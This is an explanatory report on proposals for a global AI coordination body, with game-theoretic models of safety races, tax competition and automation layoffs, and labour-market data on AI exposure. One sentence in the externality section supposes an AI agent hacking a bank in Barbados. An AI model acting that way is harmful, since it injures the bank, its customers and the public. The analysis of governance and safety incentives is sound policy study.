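# Global coordination bodies for AI and the tension between developer profit and public economic security

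## What a global AI body would do, and how profit and economic security conflict

On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it backed by credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

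Such a framework would probably need a global coordination body to run it. This would be an international organisation or standing forum through which states agree on how companies and governments develop and deploy AI, and perhaps check compliance. It would mainly deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models with money from investors who expect a return. Other people may bear costs that do not appear in the companies' accounts, such as those from cyberattacks, lost work or reduced public services.

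Guterres's list, reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying them. Nothing on the list concerns wages, jobs or taxes. He did speak about inequality at the summit, and he has proposed a separate fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries. Most of the literature also treats AI safety separately from economic questions.

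### The jobs a global body might take on

| Job | What the body would do | Bearing on safety | Bearing on economic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Gather experts to judge what AI can do and what effects it has | Strong | Strong, if the experts study jobs and incomes |
| Standard-setting | Write common rules for testing, securing and releasing models | Strong | Slight; common rules ease trade |
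| Verification | Check by inspection, records or technical means that parties keep an agreement | Strong | Slight, unless the agreement covers tax or labour |
| Emergency response | Spread warnings, coordinate repairs, cut off a dangerous system | Strong | Some; outages hit banks and public services |
| Control of access | Decide who may obtain advanced chips and models | Strong | Strong, for good or ill |
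| Redistribution | Move computing power, cheap access or money towards people who would otherwise lose out | Slight | Strong |

The UN has already started on assessment, with a panel of 40 experts. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres assigned the panel to assess AI's effects "across economies and societies", so its remit covers both columns of the table.

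*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale of verification that runs from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, through outside review of national regulators, as in civil aviation, to inspections of large data centres. The paper adds that states may find it harder to agree on more intrusive schemes.

The two goals conflict over access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries should be able to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. This would give governments a strong reason to regulate, but it would also shut out any country that cannot build a regulator. Belfield would therefore have the agency promote access and benefit-sharing as well as police safeguards. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing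 a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a largely Chinese group of experts, is more critical of chip restrictions, treating export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three forms of redistribution: sharing resources (computing power, training, data), sharing access (lower prices in poorer countries), and sharing money (a portion of profits, or a global fund that holds shares in AI companies). Money gives recipients the most choice and could go directly to people who have lost wages. But sharing it faces significant practical hurdles, and companies may refuse to do it.

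Research on global AI bodies gives more attention to safety than to distributing benefits. Ho and colleagues rated eight functions against four objectives. They gave safe development and use a "yes" or a "maybe" under all eight, but gave spreading beneficial technology a "no" under five, including standards, monitoring and control of inputs. Protecting jobs or incomes is not among the four objectives, and they mention distributive effects as a matter for domestic rules. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models, only one of which is about distributing benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) excludes labour markets and global inequality because the treaty proposals it reviews do not directly apply to those issues.

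Politics explains part of this. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI institutions and agreements from 0 to 2 on how much each stresses closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Of the eight Western and like-minded ones, six scored 0 and none scored 2. The UN bodies, the African Union's strategy and China's two proposals all scored 2. The scores are interpretations of founding documents, so they measure emphasis, not results. In those documents, "development" mostly means access to AI and the skills to use it, so a country could close that gap and still have clerks out of work.

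### What economic security means, and how AI could harm it

Economic security is people's protection against losing work, income and public services, within and between countries. AI could weaken it in at least five ways.

Displacement is the obvious one: a company buys a system and lets people go. Falling wages are a separate problem, because they reach people who keep their jobs. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, puts the reasoning into a line of algebra. In an industrial economy, output is

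$$Y = A\,F(K, L)$$

where $A$ is technology, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. Companies can keep adding capital but cannot manufacture workers, so labour is the bottleneck, and wages rose along with output, which has grown about 20-fold in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. Now suppose that machines, $M$, can do everything a person can do. Output becomes

$$Y = A\,F(K, L + M)$$

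and a machine counts as one more worker. No employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job, and that cost falls as companies build more machines. The conclusion leans heavily on the word "everything", which for Korinek includes physical work by robots. Korinek also lists reasons why demand for people could last for a time: customers who trust a human more, laws that require a human judge or doctor, and jobs such as childcare where the human contact is what the customer pays for.

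A third channel is public budgets. Korinek points out that social insurance is tied to work, since people earn a pension through decades of employment and, in many countries, get health cover through a job. Many governments also fund these schemes with taxes on wages. If wages shrink as a share of the economy, that revenue falls just as more people need help.

The other two channels cross borders. One is dependence on a few foreign suppliers. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have none, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). A government that runs its hospitals or its tax office on a foreign model has little choice but to accept the supplier's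 prices, and it has no alternative if the service stops. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also worries about being unable to stop a foreign service. She wants a "kill switch" to be a condition of sale, so that small states can cut off a foreign lab's models in an emergency, allAfrica reported.

Poorer countries also risk being excluded from AI's gains. They have often grown by selling cheap labour, which automation makes less valuable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites estimates that these countries may face less automation in the short run but also lack the infrastructure to gain much from AI. A national government can tax the winners at home and compensate the losers, but Korinek notes that no well-established institution does this between countries on a large scale.

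### Where profit and the public interest part

Profit funds much of what the public wants. Guterres said in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that private investment in AI infrastructure reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. Companies looking for customers also spread the technology voluntarily. Clare and colleagues note that prices for advanced models are falling fast and that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. They take seriously the possibility that markets will spread AI widely enough to make special sharing schemes unnecessary.

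In a hypothetical case, an insurer pays its clerks $30 million a year. A frontier developer offers a system that does the same work for $10 million, of which the developer spends $2 million on chips and electricity. The insurer switches and passes the whole saving on in lower premiums. Customers gain $20 million, the developer gains $8 million, and the clerks lose $30 million. If the clerks find other jobs that pay $25 million, the combined gain is $23 million a year. If they find no work, there is a combined loss of $2 million, and the state loses the tax on their wages and owes them benefits. The case for growth therefore depends on what happens to the clerks next, and neither the insurer nor the developer has a financial reason to care about that.

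If the developer is in another country, the clerks' home country gets the $20 million in cheaper premiums and bears the $30 million in lost wages, but it receives none of the $8 million in profit and may not be able to tax it. The home country still gains $15 million if the clerks find new jobs, but loses $10 million if they don't. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes the related point that AI's value may depend on workers, data, minerals and public research in many countries, so treating the profits as belonging only to the headquarters country could deepen inequality.

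No safety test would catch any of this, since the system works as intended. Safety raises a different conflict, which economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who acts. If an AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, the bank and its customers suffer, and the developer pays nothing unless a court or a law requires it to. Asked at the summit whether the developer should pay, Mottley said yes. Testing costs the developer money and takes time, during which a rival may release first. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry are driving an "uncontrolled race" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Governments face similar pressure, which is the main economic argument for acting globally. A country that taxes or regulates AI companies on its own may lose their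 investment to a neighbour. If every country reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its standards or taxes for fear of losing business.

### Treaties, organisations, forums and promises

A treaty is a written agreement under which states accept legal duties. It binds only the states that consent to it, and many treaties let them withdraw. A standing organisation, which states usually set up by treaty, has staff, a budget and rules for taking decisions, and continues working between meetings. A forum is a place to talk, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Camelli and de Mooij write that it runs for two days a year, involves no negotiations and received no new regular budget from the UN. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if the company or state breaks it. In September 2026,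 President Donald Trump and technology executives produced an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

No world government enforces any of these, so "binding" means less than it does in domestic law. A state that breaks a treaty has broken the law, but the pressure to comply comes from other states, which can withhold trade, technology or their own compliance. Ho and colleagues note that countries keep out flights from places that lack certification under international aviation standards. They also note that many states follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members, because they think it is in their own interest. A rule with no legal force can therefore constrain a government more than a treaty that nobody enforces. President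 Emmanuel Macron of France seemed to have this in mind at Bridgetown, when he argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI security, before they get access to markets.

Treaties generally place duties on states rather than companies, so an AI treaty would restrain OpenAI only once the United States had turned it into domestic rules. Alternatively, a jurisdiction with a large market can pass a law that covers foreign sellers, as the European Union has done.

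Guey and colleagues scored each body's formal structure, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act scored 5, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel together scored 3, and China's proposed organisation scored 1. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several overlapping bodies, rather than a single one, will each do part of the work.

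### The main actors

- The United Nations has 193 member states and the best claim to speak for everyone, but little money for AI.
- The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a code of conduct for AI developers, the Hiroshima Process.
- The United States is home to most of the leading frontier developers and restricts exports of advanced chips.
- China, the other leading AI power, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, open to any sovereign state.
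- The European Union has fewer frontier developers but a large market and a binding AI law.
- Smaller states mostly buy AI from abroad; 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, Guterres said.
- Frontier developers disagree among themselves. OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence in 2023, and executives linked to Anthropic and OpenAI have since urged a slowdown, while the head of Meta wants to press ahead.

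### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from their assumptions, such as when rivals will cut corners on safety, but not whether those assumptions are true. In Korinek's equation, for example, the wage forecast improves if people are assumed to remain better than machines at some valuable tasks.

Economic measurements record what has already happened to jobs, pay and ownership. The figures are published late, and economists struggle to separate AI's effects from those of interest rates or trade. Because models improve within months, the figures may also reflect older systems than the ones companies now use.

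Older global bodies prove, as models and statistics cannot, that governments have sometimes let foreign inspectors in or agreed on common rules against their short-term interest. Whether this lesson applies to AI is open to dispute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the objections to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, including that AI moves faster than institutions and that there is no shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima.

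Design studies test whether a scheme is coherent in theory and identify what it would need in practice. Their findings here are often discouraging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals for controlling computing power all depend on tools, such as usage meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough.

The record of AI agreements and companies since 2023 is the most direct evidence, because it covers what people did when money was at stake. But it is short and includes no global body that could enforce anything on a frontier developer. Surveys can show whether voters would support such a body and what they would want from it, though a popular design may still fail.

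## Formal models of competition between firms and between states

A game between two companies, with invented numbers, illustrates much of the theory of AI competition. Before releasing an AI system, each company can test it carefully or cut testing short. If both test carefully, each earns 10. If only one cuts testing short, it reaches customers first and earns 12, while its careful rival earns 3. If both cut testing short, neither gets a head start, faults drive some customers away, and each earns 6. People outside the two companies lose 4 for each company that cuts testing short.

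| | The companies earn | Outsiders lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10 and 10 | 0 | 20 |
| One cuts | 12 and 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Both cut | 6 and 6 | 8 | 4 |

Each company does better by cutting, whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't cut, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival does. So both cut, and each ends up with 6 when it could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

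Suppose an inspector now detects cutting with probability $p$ and fines the company 10. The expected fine is $10p$, or 2.5 at $p = 0.25$. At that level, a company with a careful rival gets 9.5 by cutting and 10 by taking care, so it stays careful. If its rival cuts, it gets 3.5 by cutting and 3 by taking care, so it cuts too. "All careful" and "all cut" are both stable, and the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Talk can help, because a company that trusts its rival to be careful wants to be careful as well. Below $p = 0.2$, talk doesn't help, because a company does better by cutting even if its rival keeps its word. Above $p = 0.3$, care is best whatever the rival does.

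The fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 3. An inspector who catches one case in ten needs a fine above 30, and a fine of 2 is too small even if the inspector catches everyone. Verification and penalties therefore change little in this game unless they are used together.

The companies' shared interest can also conflict with everyone else's. Suppose that cutting together paid them 11 each. They would agree to do it, because they would earn a joint 22 instead of 20, and outsiders would still lose 8. An industry agreement resolves the conflict between the companies, but it may not protect the public.

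### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a probability of disaster to a contest of this kind. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

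Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, their own included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so the gain is $\varepsilon s e/\mu$. The cost is an extra $\varepsilon$ of disaster risk in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when gain equals cost:

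$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{probability of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A higher $\mu$ lowers it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If $\mu$ is larger than $en$, teams choose total safety and the risk is zero.

If the teams know everything about each other, the strongest team can base its safety level, $s$, on its lead over the runner-up, $\Delta$. The runner-up can draw level by setting its safety $\Delta$ below the leader's, which is worth $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. Overtaking is unattractive only while $s \leq \Delta/e$, so the leader sets its safety no higher than $\Delta/e$. With maximum enmity ($e = 1$) and a lead of 0.3, the winner launches with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

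Setting $\mu = 2$ in the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks. When teams also know each other's capabilities, having a close rival adds to the pressure. Extra teams can make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

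Taken literally, this result is awkward for a global coordination body, which would want to know how far along every team is. But it depends on strong assumptions. One team takes the whole prize, every team dislikes every other equally, and each chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond when a rival cheats.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the single choice. Two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The result turns on the effective hazard $\lambda$, a measure of how dangerous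 it would be for both to race forever:

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing is stable, and so is "pacing", in which firms advance only as fast as safety research.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The model has the same structure as the inspector's game, with the danger to the firms' own profits in place of the fine. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. A harm that falls entirely on other people, such as a clerk's lost wages, does not deter the firms in this model, however large it is.

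Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. If a firm can hide a new model for a while before deploying it, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. The conclusions differ because of timing. In the 2013 model, news about a rival can only change how much a team gambles, while in the newer model it also lets a firm respond to a breach. Companies and governments react to each other over months and years, so the newer model seems the better guide to inspection. Inspectors could also report on precautions without publishing how capable each model is, which would address some of Armstrong and colleagues' concern.

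Poor monitoring can also lead to a war of attrition. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot monitor each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give way.

Another group of models replaces the calculating company with populations of players that follow simple strategies. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers avoid the cost of safety and move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance of exposure, after which customers refuse the unsafe product and the developer earns nothing that round. If an unsafe developer works twice as fast as a safe rival, it takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. A chance of exposure above one in four removes that advantage, leaving aside the cost of safety and any final prize. Because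 the penalty comes from customers, it works only if they learn that the product is unsafe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts figures on the gap between racing and coordination. They describe a scenario and are not estimates. Three frontier developers split their compute between serving customers, safety research and making models more capable. The period in question runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative danger by at least

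$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and $\pi$ is that prize's share of the industry's final value. With $N = 3$, $r = 0.25$ percent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule it is just $r$, or 0.25 percent, because a delay that everyone shares does not change who wins.

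| Scenario | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three, under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

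In the model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because rivals only partly match its slowdown. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves much of the risk in place. If every developer had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk in the race would fall from 75 to 54 percent, and developers would offset some of the improvement by racing faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or speed limit, so in the model each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

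Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every capability finding at once, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some research, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Another option is to change what the winner receives. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that model's terms, a developer that expects a share of its rival's winnings has less enmity and less reason to take risks.

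### When every firm automates at once

Worker displacement needs a different model. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for those firms. Each firm can save 5 by replacing one worker with AI. The worker then spends less, which reduces the ten firms' sales by 6 in total, or 0.6 each. A firm that automates alone gains $5 - 0.6 = 4.4$. If all ten automate, each saves 5 but loses 6 in sales, so each is 1 worse off. A firm that then rehired its worker while the others stayed automated would lose a further 4.4.

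Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built the model behind this example. The lost sales per job are

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

where $w$ is the wage, $\eta$ is the part of lost pay that a new job or a benefit replaces, and $\lambda$ is the part of income that workers spend on these firms' products. A wage of 10, a quarter of it replaced, and 80 percent of income spent with the ten firms gives the 6 in the example. The externality falls on rival firms as well as on workers, so even a planner who cared only about profits would want less automation. More competition makes it worse, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the sales it destroys. A monopolist would bear all of it and would not automate too much.

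The paper compares six remedies. In the ten-firm example they work out as follows:

| Remedy | Effect on the ten firms |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Sales rise by the same amount whatever a firm does, so automating still gains it 4.4 |
| A 20 percent tax on profits | The gain shrinks to 3.5, and firms still automate |
| Workers receive half of all profits | Each firm feels 0.9 of the lost 6 instead of 0.6, and still automates |
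| An agreement among nine firms | The nine would hold back, but the tenth automates, and each member gains 4.4 by leaving |
| Retraining or wage insurance that replaces 40 percent of lost pay | Lost sales fall to 4.8, so all ten automate and each gains 0.2 |
| A tax of 5.4 on each automated job | Automating now loses a firm 1, so none does it |

The 5.4 is the loss that automating one job causes the other nine firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only this tax fully corrects the problem. The example is sensitive to $\eta$. In the retraining row, raising it from 25 to 40 percent turns the firms' joint loss into a small gain, although the workers still lose money.

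The paper's illustrative figures also give a milder result than the ten-firm case. If AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and 30 percent of lost pay is replaced, some automation is good for the firms as a group. In a highly competitive market, however, they automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

The loss itself is open to doubt. In the basic model, the firms keep producing the same quantity of goods and lost spending lowers prices, so anyone who keeps an income can buy more with it. The paper concedes, in its extension on more productive AI, that measuring welfare in money misses some of this gain.

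A further objection is that every dollar of output is income to someone, and owners of capital spend or invest what workers no longer receive. The blog post *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* makes this objection to a different forecast of AI-driven collapse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply to a version of it. In the ten-firm example, owners would have to spend 6 in the same sector for every 5 they saved to cancel the loss. This is a good answer for one sector but a weaker one for the world economy, where money spent on data centres is still somebody's sales. The trap looks more plausible for a single country, because profits and AI fees can flow abroad.

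*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where firms either keep teams of specialists, who spend their wages nearby, or pay an outside supplier for each use of its AI. If firms expect a busy market, they keep their teams, and the wages keep the market busy. If they expect a slump, they automate, and the loss of wages causes one. Both outcomes can be stable, but every firm earns more when all keep their teams. A permanent tax is unnecessary because a temporary transfer from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams can move the region back to the better outcome, though rebuilding a lost team is costly. Which paper is right depends on how much local wages raise local sales, which neither paper measures.

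Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion in a model with no slump in demand. Displaced workers need time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to get by in the meantime. Firms ignore that automation lowers these workers' incomes just when borrowing is hardest. A government would therefore slow automation on efficiency grounds alone, and in the calibrated model the best policy raises welfare by 4 percent. Beraja and Zorzi still find important gains when social insurance is generous, which weakens the case for relying only on benefits paid after workers are displaced.

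*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models several sectors that adopt AI while society learns how dangerous it is. In the model, the best path is gradual adoption that usually speeds up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. One rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, which suggests that a global standard would need different terms for, say, hospitals and advertising.

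Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies pay after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. In the two-company game, if a careless company had to pay outsiders the 4 it cost them, it would earn 8 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one. A careful company would earn 10 and 3, so both would be careful without any inspector. But if victims could collect only half the time, a company with a careless rival would again earn more by being careless. Foreign victims may well collect even less often, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

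### From firms to states

Governments can fall into the same trap over tax. Suppose two countries each host AI companies that make 100 in profit, and each collects 20 by taxing that profit at 20 percent. One country cuts its rate to 15 percent, and half of the other's companies move there. The first country now collects 22.5 and the second collects 10. The second then matches the cut, the companies move back, and both countries end up collecting 15.

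The trap depends on how easily companies move. If only a fifth of them would move to a country that cuts its rate, that country collects 18 and is worse off than before. Undercutting starts to pay when more than a third would move. Small countries are tempted sooner. A small country that hosts 10 in profit collects 2 at the higher rate, but it collects 6 if a lower rate draws in another 30. An agreement among large countries has to offer small countries something or remove the gain from undercutting, as the global minimum tax is meant to do by letting other countries collect what a low-tax country leaves untaxed.

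A tax on automation has the same weakness. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a country acting alone could push adoption offshore. For example, a bank that would owe 5.4 for automating its call centre could buy the service from an automated centre abroad instead, and its staff would still lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border charge like those in some carbon policies.

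National rules are often enough when they apply to what a company sells rather than where it operates. A developer that earns 30 in a country will pay 5 to comply with that country's rules, and it can't avoid them by moving its headquarters. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug makers, who compete hard and hurry to market, rarely race to the bottom on safety because regulators demand extensive tests before sale, companies are liable for failures, and doctors, patients and insurers prefer proven products. AI developers mostly don't face these pressures, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

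Countries with small markets have less bargaining power. If a developer earns 3 in a country and complying with its rules costs 5, the developer will leave. If ten such countries adopt a single rule, the developer can earn 30 across them and compliance still costs 5. This is a good argument for common standards, even without a treaty on catastrophic risk. However, market rules do not address a dangerous model that its developer never sells in the country concerned.

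When harms cross borders, some states may form a club and penalise those that stay out. In a simple example, ten equal countries can each adopt a safety rule. Each adoption costs the adopter 5 a year and gives every country, including the adopter, a benefit of 2. If all ten adopt the rule, each is 15 better off, but any single country would save 3 by not adopting it. Now each club member imposes a tariff that costs an outsider 0.5 a year. A country that leaves a club of five faces four tariffs, which cost it 2 in total. This is less than the 3 it saves, so members leave and the club collapses. In a club of eight, leaving costs 3.5, so the members stay. The two outsiders lose 4 a year to tariffs, which is more than they save by staying out, so they join.

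A club needs a critical mass at the start, which a few large markets can supply. The penalty must hurt outsiders more than joining would, but hurt members little enough that they will impose it. Jurisdictional certification, as in Belfield's proposal to let only certified countries import advanced chips, relies on this logic. It works poorly against a country that already has the chips and the leading developers, since there is little to withhold. Safety is also harder to coordinate than tax in one respect, because a tax club can tolerate a holdout or two, while a single reckless developer outside a safety club might be enough to cause a disaster.

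### Do the great powers face a prisoner's dilemma?

Many who favour racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks think the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that people overestimate the winner's advantage, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. On those assumptions, a country may do better by holding back.

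*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a model in which the size of the winner's advantage, $W$, can vary. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and $1 - W$ if it loses safely. The safety level is 0.85 for a racing country and 1 under a moratorium. If we read 0.85 as the chance of avoiding disaster and value disaster at 0, two equally matched countries that both pause can each expect $1 - W/2$, while a country that races against a pausing rival can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. Pausing together is worth 0.9 to each country when $W = 0.2$, so neither gains by racing, but only 0.75 when $W = 0.5$, so racing may be better. People who disagree about a moratorium may therefore disagree mainly about how much worse it would be to come second.

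A pause also has to deter cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that two rival countries can keep to a pause when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This becomes harder over time if countries keep installing compute, because a secret project can then catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds until month 18.9. A treaty that limited AI research but let data centres grow would therefore need inspection to keep improving.

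### What the models leave out

The results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The 75 percent risk in Gan's race comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and halving the advantage of arriving early lowers the risk to 49 percent. The value of delay is also an assumption. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra months, developers in this model would not slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. Engineers would have to estimate how much safety an extra year would add, since it cannot be derived from the model.

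Most of the models also have identical players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations. Its model has two identical rivals and a fixed rate of learning about safety, while the actual contest may include private companies and smaller states. A developer with ample funds would choose a different level of caution from one that will run out of money next year.

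Like most of the literature, the models treat safety and jobs separately. In Gan's model, the common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out losses to anyone else. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model doesn't include dangerous systems. Both strands of research favour a slower pace than the market would produce, so a limit on speed might both improve safety and help workers, but nobody has worked out what would happen to wages under a safety treaty.

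The inspector is the least realistic figure in these models. In the two-company game, the inspector is honest, has the right to enter, and catches cheating with an assumed probability. A real inspectorate has to work to have any chance of catching cheating, with a limited budget and only as much access as the governments it inspects allow.

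## Measurements of jobs, incomes and the concentration of AI

Economists have not found widespread job losses from AI. In the United States and Denmark, they have found falling employment among young people in occupations where AI is most capable, but they disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

### Payroll and register data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks American workers through the records of the payroll company ADP. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of Danish workers, which asked whether they and their employers used AI chatbots, to government records of pay and hours.

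| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month | 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations, by age group | Workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots, and similar ones that didn't |
| Result | Employment at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed ones | No effect on pay or hours; the estimates rule out average effects above 2% |

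Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. For every 100 jobs this age group held in the exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if employment had grown as it did in the other occupations, so the shortfall is 19 percent. A year earlier it was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way.

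Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task or ask for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations where users most often handed over tasks, but showed no such pattern where they mainly asked for help.

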